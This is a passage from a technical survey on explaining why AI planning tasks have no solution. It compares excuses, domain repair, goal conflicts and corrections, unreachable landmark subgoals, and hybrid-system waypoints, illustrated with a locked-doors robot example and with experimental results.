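The number of edits can be a poor measure of how sensible a change is. An edit to the starting state changes the truth of one fluent, so the smallest change that makes the delivery task solvable puts the driver at the depot while leaving them at the coffee shop. Users therefore have to add plausibility conditions to ψ, for example that nobody can be in two places at once. Gigante and colleagues don't consider changes to the effects of actions. Such a change might be impossible to carry out, such as an action no longer using up resources, or it might make the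 goal an effect of the first action.

Changes to the goal can be just as uninformative. An edit to the goal adds or removes one state that counts as success, so a single edit can make any state the robot can reach count as success. Without further conditions, the Keys task would become solvable with one edit that adds the starting state to the goal.

Gigante and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a scenario exists within a given number of edits. The problem is PSPACE-complete for changes to the starting state or the goal, in both the existential and the universal version, and for existential scenarios that change preconditions. For universal scenarios that change preconditions, they prove only that the problem lies in NEXP^NP, a class that is probably much larger than PSPACE. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, point out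 that nobody knows whether this bound is tight. Gigante and colleagues leave practical algorithms to later work, so they have no running times to compare with those for excuses.

### Repairing the description of an action

If the fault is in the description of an action, a change to the starting state may hide it. Suppose door 2 is unlocked, but whoever wrote the Keys task forgot to specify that picking up a key puts it in the robot's hand. The task has no plan, because the robot can never get hold of key 1. There would be a plan if the robot started with key 1 in its hand, so that change is a correct excuse. But an owner who gives the robot the key will have the same problem with the next locked door.

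Sometimes no change to the starting state helps. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues (2023), in *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects*, give the example of a robot barman that has to reuse a glass. The cleaning action is missing its main effect, which is that the glass becomes clean. Starting with a clean glass doesn't solve the problem, because the glass gets dirty again.

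Their method also turns the search for a repair into a planning task. After each action in the plan, the planner can add a missing effect to that action, but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the barman task, it cleans the glass, adds "the glass is clean" as a new effect of cleaning, and continues planning. The finished plan reaches the goal and shows which effects the planner had to add.

Many repairs will work, including making the goal an effect of some action, so Gragera and colleagues penalize repairs that they consider unlikely. The penalty is 30 for the first new effect added to an action, 250 for another added to the same action, and 150 for making a goal true directly. They found these numbers by experiment and used them for every domain.

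The method was tested on 278 tasks from seven domains, after one to four effects were deleted from each. An optimal search found a repair for 153 tasks, and a faster search found one for 249. The repairs often restored the right fact but attached it to the wrong action. When one effect was missing in the Rovers domain, the optimal search solved five tasks, restoring the right fact in four of them but attaching it to the right action in only one. A repair that changes the wrong action makes the task solvable but misleads the person debugging it about where the error is. In the Goldminer domain, where each task has a single goal, the repair with the lowest total penalty was usually to make that goal an effect of an action, even though this carried an extra penalty.

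Model repair means changing a planning model until it meets a set of requirements, and Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati surveyed it in 2025. Some methods narrow the choice of repairs by asking the user for more information. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) uses plans that the user knows would work in reality and plans that the user knows would fail. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues add observations of actions to their earlier method in *On the Gains from Using Action Observations in Domain Repair* (2025). Sheng and Bercher let the user state general patterns, such as a robot arm never picking up a second block before putting down the first. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses language models to infer from a faulty action's name what the action should do.

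In the barman task, a single correct plan would help greatly by showing that the glass has to be clean when the robot reuses it and that the robot cleans it just before. A plan can also make the computation easier, because repairing a model to fit a given plan is NP-complete, while finding a repair without one involves deciding whether a plan exists, which is PSPACE-complete.

### Does an excuse explain why there was no plan?

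One can object that an excuse identifies a change that would make a task solvable without explaining why it was unsolvable. Aspirin would relieve a headache, but a lack of aspirin didn't cause it. Similarly, giving the robot a new key to door 1 would make the Keys task solvable wherever the other keys were, so this excuse doesn't reveal that each existing key is behind the door that the other one opens. Gigante and colleagues seem to accept the distinction. They call their scenarios "prescriptive and prospective", and they ask how to change the task.

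One reply is that causes and counterfactuals are closely related. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work on counterfactuals Göbelbecker and colleagues cite, held roughly that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The robot would have succeeded if door 2 had been unlocked, so the locked door is one cause of its failure. This answers the objection for excuses about facts already in the task. It doesn't help much with the new key, which resembles the aspirin.

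A better reply is that a single excuse gives only part of the reason, but a full set of excuses can give all of it. Welt, Lodemann and colleagues (2025) present the mathematics behind this in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*. They look for the smallest set of variables, excluding any that appear in the goal, whose removal makes a task solvable. A variable is a feature of the world, such as the position of key 1, and removing it means that no action depends on it any more.

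Here, a fix is a set of variables whose removal makes the task solvable. An obstacle is a set of variables for which the task stays unsolvable even if only that set and the goal variables are kept. Every fix must contain at least one variable from every obstacle, because any obstacle left intact would still block the goal. Conversely, any set that contains a variable from every obstacle is a fix. Knowing all the minimal fixes is therefore enough to work out all the minimal obstacles, and vice versa.

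Apart from the robot's position, which is in the goal, the Keys task has four variables: the positions of the two keys and the locks on the two doors. Removing any one of them makes the task solvable, so each is a fix by itself, and an obstacle has to contain all four. This one obstacle is the reason the robot can't get into room 1. Key 1 is behind door 2, key 2 is behind door 1, and both doors are locked. Each of the four excuses in the circle changes a different part of this arrangement. An owner who hears all four will probably see the whole arrangement, but may not after hearing only one.

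This becomes harder in larger tasks, where there can be exponentially many fixes. Welt and colleagues avoid listing them all. Their program finds a few obstacles, computes the smallest set that contains a variable from each, and checks whether removing this set makes the task solvable. If it doesn't, the program uses the failure to find another obstacle. With a limit of about half an hour per task, this method solved 329 tasks, while trying sets in order of size solved 50.

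Even the smallest fix can be too large to explain much. In one domain, the fixes the program found contained an average of 15 out of 25 variables, and a user who learns that a task would be solvable without 15 of its variables hasn't learned much. But Welt and colleagues modified competition tasks to control how large the fixes had to be, and they know of no collection of tasks with real modelling errors, so nobody can yet say how many changes people's actual mistakes usually need.

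### Who decides which changes are small

All these methods need someone to decide which changes are allowed and how much weight to give each one. Counting changes is simple, but it ignores who could make them. In the taxi example, a program that counts changes would treat lifting the city's limit on passengers and giving the company a third car as equally small changes. The customer can't do either, the company might be able to send another car, and only the city can change the limit.

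In their tests, Göbelbecker and colleagues set a penalty of 0.5 for filling in a missing value and 1 for changing a known one. This suits a robot whose camera often misses things, because it favours excuses about what the robot may have failed to see. It would suit a fully mapped house less well, where the important difference is that keys are easier to move than locks. The penalties that Gragera and colleagues use reflect a guess about how people make mistakes when they write planning tasks. Different penalties would have produced different repairs, and a user who sees only the result has no way of knowing this.

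Showing several excuses would leave more of the choice to the user, but the list could be long. Göbelbecker and colleagues suspect that the number of acceptable excuses grows drastically as more facts go missing, which would explain why their optimal search slowed so much on badly damaged tasks. Existing methods also do little to help users compare different kinds of change. In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) found very few systems that combine even two of the main kinds, which are changes to the starting state, the actions and the goal. None of the repair methods they reviewed creates new actions from scratch, and the field has no systematic way to compare, say, a new action with a different goal. If the owner in the Keys task wanted to choose between moving a key, fitting the robot with a tool that forces locks, and asking it to do something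 else, they would have to compare those options on their own.

Some tasks have no plan by design. Pozanco and colleagues remark that the term "model repair" presupposes a fault, but a locked door may be a precaution. In penetration testing, an excuse shows how little would have to go wrong for an attacker to break in, which is useful to both the security team and the attacker.

The same problem arises when a robot is told to bring a book without using the stairs because the baby is on them. If the planning task contains a fluent for whether the robot may use the stairs, the smallest excuse could be that the robot would succeed if it were allowed to use them. A plausibility condition could exclude this answer, but someone would have to think of that condition beforehand.

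## The view that an explanation names the goals that conflict

The person who wanted the book asked the robot to bring it to the bedroom and to stay off the stairs. The robot could meet either request alone. A planner could therefore answer that no plan meets both, and leave the person to decide which one to give up. Rebecca Eifler, Jörg Hoffmann, Daniele Magazzeni and their colleagues have worked out this kind of answer in detail. They hold that a user with several wishes mostly needs to know which of them no plan can satisfy together.

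An excuse leaves the user's goal unchanged, which makes sense for a robot with one order. But a team planning a day's work for a Mars rover may want more pictures and soil samples than the battery allows, so it has to drop some of them. In *Explainable AI Planning*, Hoffmann and Magazzeni (2019) object to having users put a number on each goal and letting the planner find the best compromise, because people find it hard to state their preferences as numbers. They prefer a process that David Smith described in 2012, in which the planner proposes a plan, the user criticises it, and the planner tries again. To criticise a plan sensibly, the user has to know which other goals each change would mean giving up.

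The formal setting is oversubscription planning. Every plan must achieve the hard goals, while the other goals are soft. No plan may exceed a budget, such as an amount of fuel. In the stairs example, if the ban on using them is a hard goal, the planner will never suggest lifting it, and the person will only hear that the robot can't bring the book. However, someone has to mark the ban as hard.

### Conflicts and corrections

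A minimal unsolvable subset, or conflict, is a set of soft goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for every smaller subset. A minimal correction set, or correction, is a set of goals whose removal makes the task solvable, and restoring any one of them would make it unsolvable again.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* illustrates conflicts and corrections with a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both take up the evening, so the only conflict is {cooking, match}. All three goals together are also impossible, but that set isn't minimal, because it stays impossible without the shopping. The two corrections are {cooking} and {match}.

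Suppose that a goal B clashes with both A and C, so the conflicts are {A, B} and {B, C}. Dropping B resolves both conflicts. A user who wants to keep B must drop A and C. The corrections are therefore {B} and {A, C}. The second is minimal even though it is larger, because dropping only A or only C would leave a conflict. {A, B} is not a correction, because dropping B is enough.

In general, the corrections are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set contains at least one goal from every conflict, and a minimal one contains no unnecessary goals. Every impossible set of goals contains a conflict, so the remaining goals are achievable exactly when the removed goals include at least one from every conflict. Welt and colleagues' fixes and obstacles are related in the same way and for the same reason, with variables in place of goals. The conflicts are also the minimal hitting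 sets of the corrections. For example, the corrections {B} and {A, C} give the conflicts {A, B} and {B, C}.

Conflicts and corrections suit different questions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* lists questions from an interview with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company, including "Why is the task unsolvable?" and "How can I make the task solvable?" A single conflict answers the "why" question, since it proves that no plan exists, but it may not be enough to repair the task. If the user is told only about {A, B} and drops A, the task remains unsolvable because B still conflicts with C. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) therefore lists every conflict among the goals that the user has insisted on. One correction is enough to answer the "how" question.

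### What every plan would have to give up

The same conflicts can explain why an existing plan leaves out something the user wanted. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, define a plan property as anything that is either true or false of a plan, such as "it delivers package 0". A property *p* entails a property *q* if every plan with *p* also has *q*. Eifler and colleagues answer "Why not *p*?" by listing the properties that *p* entails, in particular what every plan with *p* must give up.

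Their example is a truck with 13 units of fuel and three packages for three different places. It can deliver any two of them but not all three, so delivering package 0 entails leaving out package 1 or package 2. This entailment depends on which plans the task allows, not on logic alone. With 16 units of fuel, it no longer holds.

To compute an answer, let Q be the goals the user asks about and T the goals that the current plan achieves. The answer consists of the smallest sets, in the sense that none contains another, among

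{C \ Q : C is a conflict and C ⊆ Q ∪ T}.

The user has to give up at least one goal from each of these sets to get Q. If the parent's current plan covers shopping and the match, and the parent asks why it leaves out cooking, the relevant conflict is {cooking, match}. Removing cooking leaves {match}, so the parent would have to miss the match to cook. If the answer contains the empty set, the goals in Q cannot all be achieved together, even without any other goals. If it contains no sets at all, the planner can add Q without giving anything up. A conflict of *n* goals can help answer 2ⁿ − 1 questions, one for each nonempty subset of its goals.

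Krarup and colleagues would instead compute one new plan that includes cooking and let the parent compare the two. Eifler and colleagues object that the plans may differ in ways unrelated to the question. The new plan might happen to leave out shopping, and the parent could wrongly conclude that cooking makes shopping impossible. An entailment avoids this mistake because it holds for every plan that includes cooking, but it doesn't show the parent what an evening with cooking would look like.

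### Wishes about how the plan unfolds

In a classical planning task, a goal concerns only the final state, but a wish that the robot stay off the stairs applies to every step of the plan. One can turn this wish into an ordinary goal by adding a fluent, "stairs unused", which is true at the start. Every action on the stairs makes it false, and no action makes it true again. The goal is then for this fluent to be true at the end.

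Eifler and colleagues use a more general version of this trick for wishes about which groups of actions a plan contains, such as "both packages travel in the same truck". The modified task has a flag for each group that changes when the plan uses an action from that group. Once the plan has achieved the hard goals, the planner switches to a second phase, in which extra actions evaluate each wish from the flags and record the result as a fluent. In a version of the truck example with a second truck and more fuel, six such wishes produced seven conflicts of three wishes each. A user who asks why the plan doesn't avoid a busy road learns that avoiding it would rule out delivering all the packages with a single truck.

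Wishes about order, such as uploading a picture of the ice before a soil sample from the rock, need more than flags. Eifler writes these as formulas in a temporal logic for finite plans. A program translates each formula into an automaton, which reads the plan step by step and ends in an accepting state if the plan fulfils the wish. In the modified task, each automaton takes one step after every rover action. The rover must always be able to continue after breaking a wish. Otherwise, the modified task would lack some of the original plans, and the program would report conflicts that don't exist.

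The user still has to think of the wishes and state them. Eifler therefore also explored learning a wish from sample plans that the user has rated good or bad.

### Finding all the conflicts

Deciding whether a set of goals is a conflict is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself, and *n* soft goals have 2ⁿ subsets. The 2020 method calls a planner on one subset at a time. It either starts with all the goals and removes them one by one, or starts with none and adds them. The planner doesn't need to test every subset, because a plan for one set also achieves every smaller set within it, and a proof that a set is impossible also rules out every larger set that contains it.

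For the parent, a search from the top first finds that all three goals together are impossible. It then tests the three pairs and finds that only the pair of cooking and the match is impossible. The single goals need no tests, because each belongs to a pair that is possible. The search settles all eight subsets with four calls to the planner. Starting from the bottom tends to be better when few goals fit together, and starting from the top when most do.

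These repeated calls waste effort, because the planner explores largely the same states each time. Eifler describes two ways to avoid this. The first computes all the states reachable within the budget, stores them as a binary decision diagram, and checks each set of goals against the diagram. The second goes through the reachable states once and records which soft goals are true in each. The search can skip a state if all the goals that still seem reachable from it already occur together in a state it has found. At the end, each of the largest recorded combinations of goals gives a correction, which consists of the goals missing from that combination. Applying the hitting-set rule to the corrections then gives the conflicts.

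Eifler tested these methods on 1,443 tasks from planning competitions, allowing 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per task. All the goals in a competition task can normally be achieved together, so Eifler created conflicts by setting the budget to a fraction of the lowest known cost of a plan that achieves them all. The table compares the single search through the states with a leading planner that looks only for one largest achievable set of goals.

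| Budget | Tasks with all conflicts found | Tasks with one largest achievable set found |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the full cost | 1,116 | 1,059 |
| 50% | 859 | 828 |
| 75% | 719 | 748 |

Finding every conflict is therefore about as hard in practice as finding one best compromise, though at the largest budget neither could be done for half the tasks. Wishes about how a plan unfolds add to the difficulty. The best method found all the conflicts in 2,695 of 4,322 tasks with up to 15 such wishes each. Where both automata and flags could express a wish, automata were slower. Computing the reachable states took up to ten times as long with automata, and up to a hundred times as long in one domain.

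A user won't want to wait half an hour for an answer during a planning session. If the list of goals is fixed, a program can compute all the conflicts beforehand and then answer questions immediately. If the user keeps adding goals, the program can compute the answer to one question at a time by treating the goals in the question as hard. This leaves fewer soft goals to combine, so questions about several goals tend to be quicker to answer than questions about one.

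### Too many conflicts to show

Most lists of conflicts in these tests were short. Among the tasks that Eifler's programs solved at all three budgets, half had fewer than six or seven conflicts. But the longest list had 74,613. It came from a domain called Gripper, in which a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. There are exactly 74,613 ways to choose 6 balls out of 22. If the budget lets the robot move any five of the balls but never six, every group of six is a separate conflict.

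The number of conflicts can grow exponentially. If a robot can achieve any *k* of *n* goals but no more, the number of conflicts is the number of ways to choose *k* + 1 goals from *n*. With 20 goals and *k* = 10, this is 167,960. Yet a user could understand the whole list from one sentence saying that the robot has time for only ten goals. Eifler and colleagues noticed the same pattern in a card game, where the program listed four conflicts, one for each group of three suits. They note that saying the player can finish only two suits would be clearer, but they leave finding such summaries automatically to later work.

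Switching to corrections sometimes helps, because there can be exponentially fewer corrections than conflicts, but there can also be exponentially more. Ten separate pairs of clashing goals give ten conflicts but 1,024 corrections, since the user has to choose which goal to drop from each pair. A family-afternoon task in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, so both lists were too long to read out.

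A program then has to choose which conflicts to show. It could pick the smallest, which is easy to grasp but may concern goals the user cares little about. Methods from constraint programming choose by a ranking of the constraints, but a user who could rank every wish would have less need to explore conflicts this way. Eifler suggests preferring conflicts that share objects with the question. Someone who asks about an X-ray image of a crater would then first see conflicts involving other X-ray images or other work at the crater. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) favours conflicts that involve the user's latest change. This seems sensible when the task was solvable before that change, because the user can immediately judge whether the change was worth it. It is less useful to someone who entered twenty wishes at once.

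### Conflicting requirements for a robot controller

Vasumathi Raman and Hadas Kress-Gazit applied a similar idea to robot control in *Towards Minimal Explanations of Unsynthesizability for High-Level Robot Behaviors* (2013). In this field, an engineer writes a specification in temporal logic of what a robot must do and how its surroundings may behave. A program then tries to construct a controller guaranteed to meet the specification. If no such controller exists, the specification is unsynthesizable, and the engineer needs to know which parts of it cause the problem.

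*Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) defines a minimal unsynthesizable core for specifications of the form φₑ ⇒ φₛ, where φₑ contains the assumptions about the surroundings and φₛ the requirements on the robot. The core is a part of φₛ that no controller can guarantee under φₑ, although a controller exists for every smaller part of it. This is a conflict in the earlier sense, with requirements in place of goals.

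Suppose a robot must keep returning to the kitchen, must never enter it while a person is there, and must switch on the hall light when it gets dark. The core consists of only the two requirements about the kitchen, because a person might stay there forever. The robot could then keep moving but never get in, which engineers call a livelock. Unlike the parent's goals, these two requirements could both be met if the person left. They conflict only because the controller has to work whatever the person does. The engineer could therefore add the assumption that people always leave the kitchen eventually, an option that doesn't appear in the core.

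A specification can have several cores of different sizes. *Unsynthesizable Cores* describes how to find a minimal core, from which nothing can be removed, rather than a minimum core, which is the smallest of all. This allows the use of existing tools that find minimal cores of logical formulas. However, a minimal core may give an engineer ten requirements when another core has only two.

### When there is only one goal

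The original Keys task has a single goal, which is for the robot to be in room 1, so the only conflict consists of that goal alone, and the only correction is to drop it. The owner already knew that the robot couldn't get into room 1, so this answer adds nothing. It doesn't mention the locked doors or the keys.

Conflicts with a single goal also occur in longer lists of goals. In Eifler's tests with the smallest budget, most conflicts consisted of one goal, because the budget was too small to achieve even that goal. Such a conflict is still somewhat useful when there are other goals. If the owner of the house with twenty lamps wants them all on and the robot in room 1, the conflict shows that the robot can switch on every lamp as long as the owner gives up on room 1. But it doesn't help an owner who cares mainly about room 1.

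Naming the conflicting goals was designed for problems where each goal is achievable alone but not all of them are achievable together, as can happen when planning a rover mission or a family afternoon. In these problems, the user often has no mistake to correct and no obstacle to remove, and only the user can decide which goals to give up. But this method can't explain every case where a planner has no solution, because some users have only one goal.

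Even with a full list, the user may want to know why the goals conflict. Suppose door 2 is unlocked, and the owner wants the robot to be in room 1 but stay out of room 2, where someone is sleeping. These goals conflict because key 1 is in room 2. An owner who has forgotten where the key is will be puzzled, since room 2 isn't on the way to room 1. Hoffmann and Magazzeni raised this problem in 2019 and suggested two ways to deal with it.

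One approach, which Eifler later developed, is to look for the smallest loosening of the task that removes the conflict. In one example, a Mars rover can't both photograph the ice and take a soil sample from the rock if its battery starts with 8 units of energy. With 9 units it can do both, provided the team gives up several other observations. The team can then decide whether the extra unit is worth it. This resembles an excuse, but the program considers only changes that the user has listed beforehand, such as more energy or a longer time window. That prevents absurd suggestions, but it also means the program will never suggest moving key 1 unless that change is on the list.

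The other suggestion is to add plan properties that fill in the steps between the conflicting wishes. In the Keys example, one could add "the robot picks up key 1". Every plan that gets the robot into room 1 has this property, and every plan with this property takes the robot into room 2. These entailments together explain the conflict. But someone has to think of adding the property about the key, and an owner who could do that would have little need for the explanation.

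## The view that an explanation names a subgoal that cannot be reached

Owners often overlook the steps between the starting state and the goal, such as picking up key 1. A program can search for these steps itself. In *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (2019), a later version of the paper with the taxi example, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues propose an explanation that gives the user the facts they are missing and names the first subgoal that every plan would have to achieve but that the robot cannot reach. In the taxi example, the missing fact is the new city regulation, and the subgoal is to have three passengers in the taxi at once.

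Sreedharan and colleagues start from the psychological finding that people tend to break a long task into subgoals. Subgoals can also help planners. If a planner has *b* options at each step and the plan has *d* steps, a blind search may have to try about *b*ᵈ sequences. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) notes that aiming for *k* subgoals one at a time can reduce this to about *k* × *b*^(*d*/*k*). With two options per step and 20 steps, four evenly spaced subgoals would reduce the number of sequences from about a million to 128.

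However, the psychological finding is about how people solve problems. This makes it plausible that people also understand a failure best as a failed subgoal, but doesn't establish it.

### Finding subgoals when there are no plans

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) describes how a program can find landmarks (the subgoals that every plan must achieve) before it starts planning, and how it can work out the order in which plans reach them. For example, if door 2 had been unlocked in the Keys task, the robot would have had to enter room 2, pick up key 1 and unlock door 1 before entering room 1. The result of each of these steps is a landmark, and the goal is always one too.

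This definition is useless in the real Keys task. Since the task has no plans, no plan leaves lamp 7 off, so "lamp 7 is on" counts as a landmark, as does every other fact.

Sreedharan and colleagues therefore take the landmarks from an abstraction, a simplified version of the task that does have plans. The program makes an abstraction by leaving some fluents out of the starting state, the goal and the actions. This can remove conditions but never adds any, so every plan for the full task also works in the abstraction, which may have other plans as well.

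Someone first has to choose which facts the program may leave out, usually ones the user might not know. Each combination of these optional facts gives one version of the task, so eight optional facts give 256 versions. The versions form a lattice, with the simplest at the top and the full task at the bottom, and each step down adds one fact.

The lattice comes from *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018), which deals with users who suggest an alternative that wouldn't work. In one example, a rover can take a rock sample only if its battery is more than 75% charged. If a user's suggestion works in a version of the task without battery levels but fails once the program adds them, the user needs to hear about the battery.

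### The Keys task in four versions

Suppose that the Keys task has two optional facts, the locks on the doors and the places of the keys. If the program leaves out the places of the keys, it also leaves out whether the robot is holding them, so the robot can unlock a door without a key. If it leaves out the locks, the robot can walk through any door. There are four versions:

| Locks | Places of the keys | Shortest plan |
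|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | Go to room 1 |
| Left out | Included | Go to room 1 |
| Included | Left out | Unlock door 1, go to room 1 |
| Included | Included | None |

The program first looks for the set of facts that makes the task unsolvable and takes the least effort to communicate. Each fact has a weight that reflects this effort. The program starts from the simplest version of the task, tries adding sets of facts in order of their total weight, and uses a planner to check whether each resulting version still has a plan. If it adds only the locks, the robot can unlock door 1 and go in. If it adds only the keys' locations, the robot can walk straight in. The owner therefore has to hear about both the locks and the keys' locations.

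The explanation works whichever of these facts the owner already knows, as long as the owner's picture of the house matches one of the versions. Facts that make the simplest version unsolvable also make any more detailed version unsolvable. An owner who already knows about the locks may hear about them again.

Next, the program looks for landmarks in the version one level up from the unsolvable one, for example the version with locks but without the places of the keys. Every plan in that version has to unlock door 1 before the robot can enter room 1, so "door 1 is unlocked" is a landmark.

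Finally, the program checks whether the robot can achieve this landmark in the unsolvable version. It can't, so the owner could get an answer like this: "Both doors are locked, and each needs its own key. Key 1 is in room 2, and key 2 is in room 1. To get into room 1, the robot would first have to unlock door 1, but it can't."

This explanation is easier to use than the certificate's list of ten fluents because it connects the arrangement of the keys to a step the owner probably expected the robot to take.

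### Why the answer still holds in the full task

Adding the twenty lamps as a third optional fact doesn't change the answer. The locks and the locations of the keys already make the task unsolvable, so the explanation doesn't need to mention the lamps. The program can also run its checks on a version of the task without them, which has one reachable state instead of over a million.

The robot's own description of the house includes the lamps, so the program must also establish that door 1 stays locked there. Leaving out fluents only removes conditions, so any sequence of actions that unlocked door 1 in the house with lamps would also unlock it in the version without them. No sequence unlocks door 1 in that version, so none does in the house with lamps either.

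The same argument works for any abstraction. If the robot can't reach a subgoal in a simplified version of the problem, it can't reach it in any version with more detail. The reverse is not true. For example, the robot can unlock door 1 when the program leaves out where the keys are, but not when it includes this.

Sreedharan and colleagues' main example is a rover that must collect a rock sample and a soil sample, then return to its starting point. The ground around the rock sample is too rough for the rover, but the operator's map doesn't show this. The lattice has four optional facts: which routes the rover can drive, whether it has equipment for soil samples, whether it has equipment for rock samples, and whether it has somewhere to store them. The operator needs to hear only about the routes. The unreachable subgoal is to be at waypoint 4, where the rock is. The operator has suggested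 where to collect the samples, and the method treats such advice as an extra constraint on the plan.

### Testing the subgoals in the right order

A robot may be able to reach each of two subgoals, but not in the order the task requires. Suppose it has to post a letter in a sealed envelope, and the letter is too thick for the envelope to close. In an abstraction that leaves out the thickness, every plan puts the letter in the envelope before sealing it. In the full task, the robot can put the letter in, and it can seal the envelope while it's empty, but it can't seal the envelope once the letter is inside. Testing each subgoal separately would not reveal this problem.

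Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this by testing each landmark together with its place in the order. They use three kinds of ordering:

- In a natural ordering, one landmark must be true at some point before another becomes true.
- In a necessary ordering, one landmark must be true immediately before another, every time the other becomes true.
- In a greedy necessary ordering, this has to hold only the first time.

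To test a landmark, the program builds a new planning task with extra fluents that record which landmarks the robot has achieved. An action counts as achieving a landmark only if the robot has already achieved the landmarks that should come before it. The goal of the new task is to achieve the landmark being tested. If no plan does this, the program reports that landmark to the user. In the letter example, it would report that the robot can't seal the envelope after putting the letter in.

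*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* describes a related problem for planners that use landmarks to guide their search. A planner that focuses on the next landmark can reach it in a way that makes later landmarks harder or impossible to reach.

If the robot can reach every landmark that the program found, the program reports the final goal as the unreachable subgoal. The program therefore always gives an answer, but this one isn't very informative. The parent who wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match can do each of these things separately, and they have no fixed order. If the program uses an abstraction that leaves out time, it will find these three landmarks and determine that each is achievable. It can then report only that the parent doesn't have time for everything, whereas the conflict {cooking, match} tells the parent to choose between cooking and the match.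 In the Keys task, which has a single goal, the landmark is more useful than a conflict because it leads to the locked door.

### Different abstractions give different subgoals

In the Keys task, the program could also have gone up to the version that includes the keys' locations but not the locks. The robot can walk straight into room 1 in that version, so the only landmark is the goal. The owner would then have heard that the robot can't get into room 1, which they already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues tell the program to go up one level but give no rule for choosing between versions on that level.

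The choice matters even more if the two locks and the places of the two keys are four separate optional facts. Leaving out any one of the four makes the task solvable, so the program can take its landmarks from four different versions:

| Fact left out | Landmarks, in order | First one the robot can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on door 1 | In room 1 | In room 1 |
| Lock on door 2 | In room 2, holding key 1, door 1 unlocked, in room 1 | In room 2 |
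| Place of key 1 | Door 1 unlocked, in room 1 | Door 1 unlocked |
| Place of key 2 | Door 2 unlocked, in room 2, holding key 1, door 1 unlocked, in room 1 | Door 2 unlocked |

The obstacles form a circle, so no subgoal is the first to fail. The same circle produced the four equally good excuses earlier. An owner who hears that the robot can't unlock door 2 may look for key 2, while one who hears about door 1 may look for key 1. Either key would solve the problem, but each owner might think there was only one thing to look for.

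The owner hears the same four facts in every case. In this task, most of the explanation comes from those facts, and the owner uses the subgoal mainly to see where to apply them.

### How long it takes and how much it tells

The program has to solve many planning tasks to produce a single explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues measured how long this takes in eight domains, with five tasks in each and a limit of 100 minutes per task. The program explained all 40 tasks. The table also compares the average size of an explanation with the size of one that tells the user everything, where size is roughly the number of places in the task's description where the disclosed fluents appear.

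| Domain | Optional facts | Average time in seconds | Cost of the explanation | Cost of telling everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4 | 8 | 11.6 | 30.2 |
| Satellite | 8 | 19 | 6 | 43.6 |
| Depots | 5 | 20 | 13 | 51 |
| Rover | 8 | 264 | 7.5 | 15.75 |
| Storage | 7 | 50 | 20 | 55.8 |
| Over-Rover | 8 | 2,047 | 29.8 | 92.6 |
| Over-tpp | 8 | 1,066 | 842.8 | 881.2 |
| Bottleneck | 3 | 504 | 60.8 | 66.2 |

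In the first five domains, the explanations had less than half the cost of telling the user everything. However, these were competition tasks that originally had plans. Sreedharan and colleagues made them unsolvable by choosing a landmark of each task and forbidding any plan from achieving it. Each task therefore had a single artificial obstacle of exactly the kind that the method is designed to find.

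The last three domains are a fairer test because they come from the 2016 competition for unsolvable tasks. The program took much longer on them, averaging 34 minutes in Over-Rover. Explanations in Over-Rover revealed about a third of what full disclosure would, but the share was 92% in Bottleneck and 96% in Over-tpp. A user in those two domains would have to learn almost the whole task before the failed subgoal made sense. With only five tasks in each of the three domains, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

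One of the Over-Rover tasks shows the method at its best. A rover with 33 units of energy had eight goals, each to send back an image or the results from a soil or rock sample. The program found that the user needed to know about the rover's energy and the energy its actions use. It also identified two goals that the rover could not achieve.

Adding more optional facts usually made the program slower, because each one can double the number of versions. Sometimes it made the program faster, because the planner could work with simpler versions that were easier to prove unsolvable.

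The method assumes that the planner can correctly recognise unsolvable tasks, both when choosing the facts and when testing the landmarks, so a timeout at either stage can leave it without an answer. A certificate of unsolvability could make the result more reliable. Testing a landmark is itself a planning task, so an independent checker could in principle use the certificate to confirm that the robot can't reach the subgoal.

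### Batteries and other quantities that change continuously

In classical planning, the world changes only when the robot acts. In a hybrid system, some quantities also change continuously between actions, such as a battery's charge while a robot is driving. No program can decide for every hybrid task whether a plan exists.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Mir Md Sajid Sarwar, reviews which special cases are still decidable. One is the timed automaton, which Wang and Abdulaziz used for temporal planning. All its clocks run at the same speed, and deciding whether it can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete, as is classical planning. But if one clock can pause like a stopwatch, the problem becomes undecidable.

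Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, extend the idea of an unreachable subgoal to hybrid systems. They describe a task as a hybrid automaton, which has a set of locations with connections between them. Each location has equations for how quantities such as charge change there, and each connection has conditions for using it. The task also sets a limit on the number of actions in a plan. Their method has four steps:

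1. Ignore the continuous quantities and keep only the map of locations and connections.
2. List every path from the start to the goal that stays within the limit, and write each one as a string of locations.
3. Find the longest common subsequence of these strings. This is the longest list of locations that all the paths visit in the same order, possibly with other locations in between. These locations are the waypoints.
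4. Bring back the continuous quantities and test the waypoints in order. The first one that the robot can't reach is the explanation.

The first step is an abstraction like those of Sreedharan and colleagues, except that it always leaves out the same things. For the last step, Sarwar and Ray use BACH, a program that turns each path into a set of linear equations and inequalities and checks whether the set has a solution.

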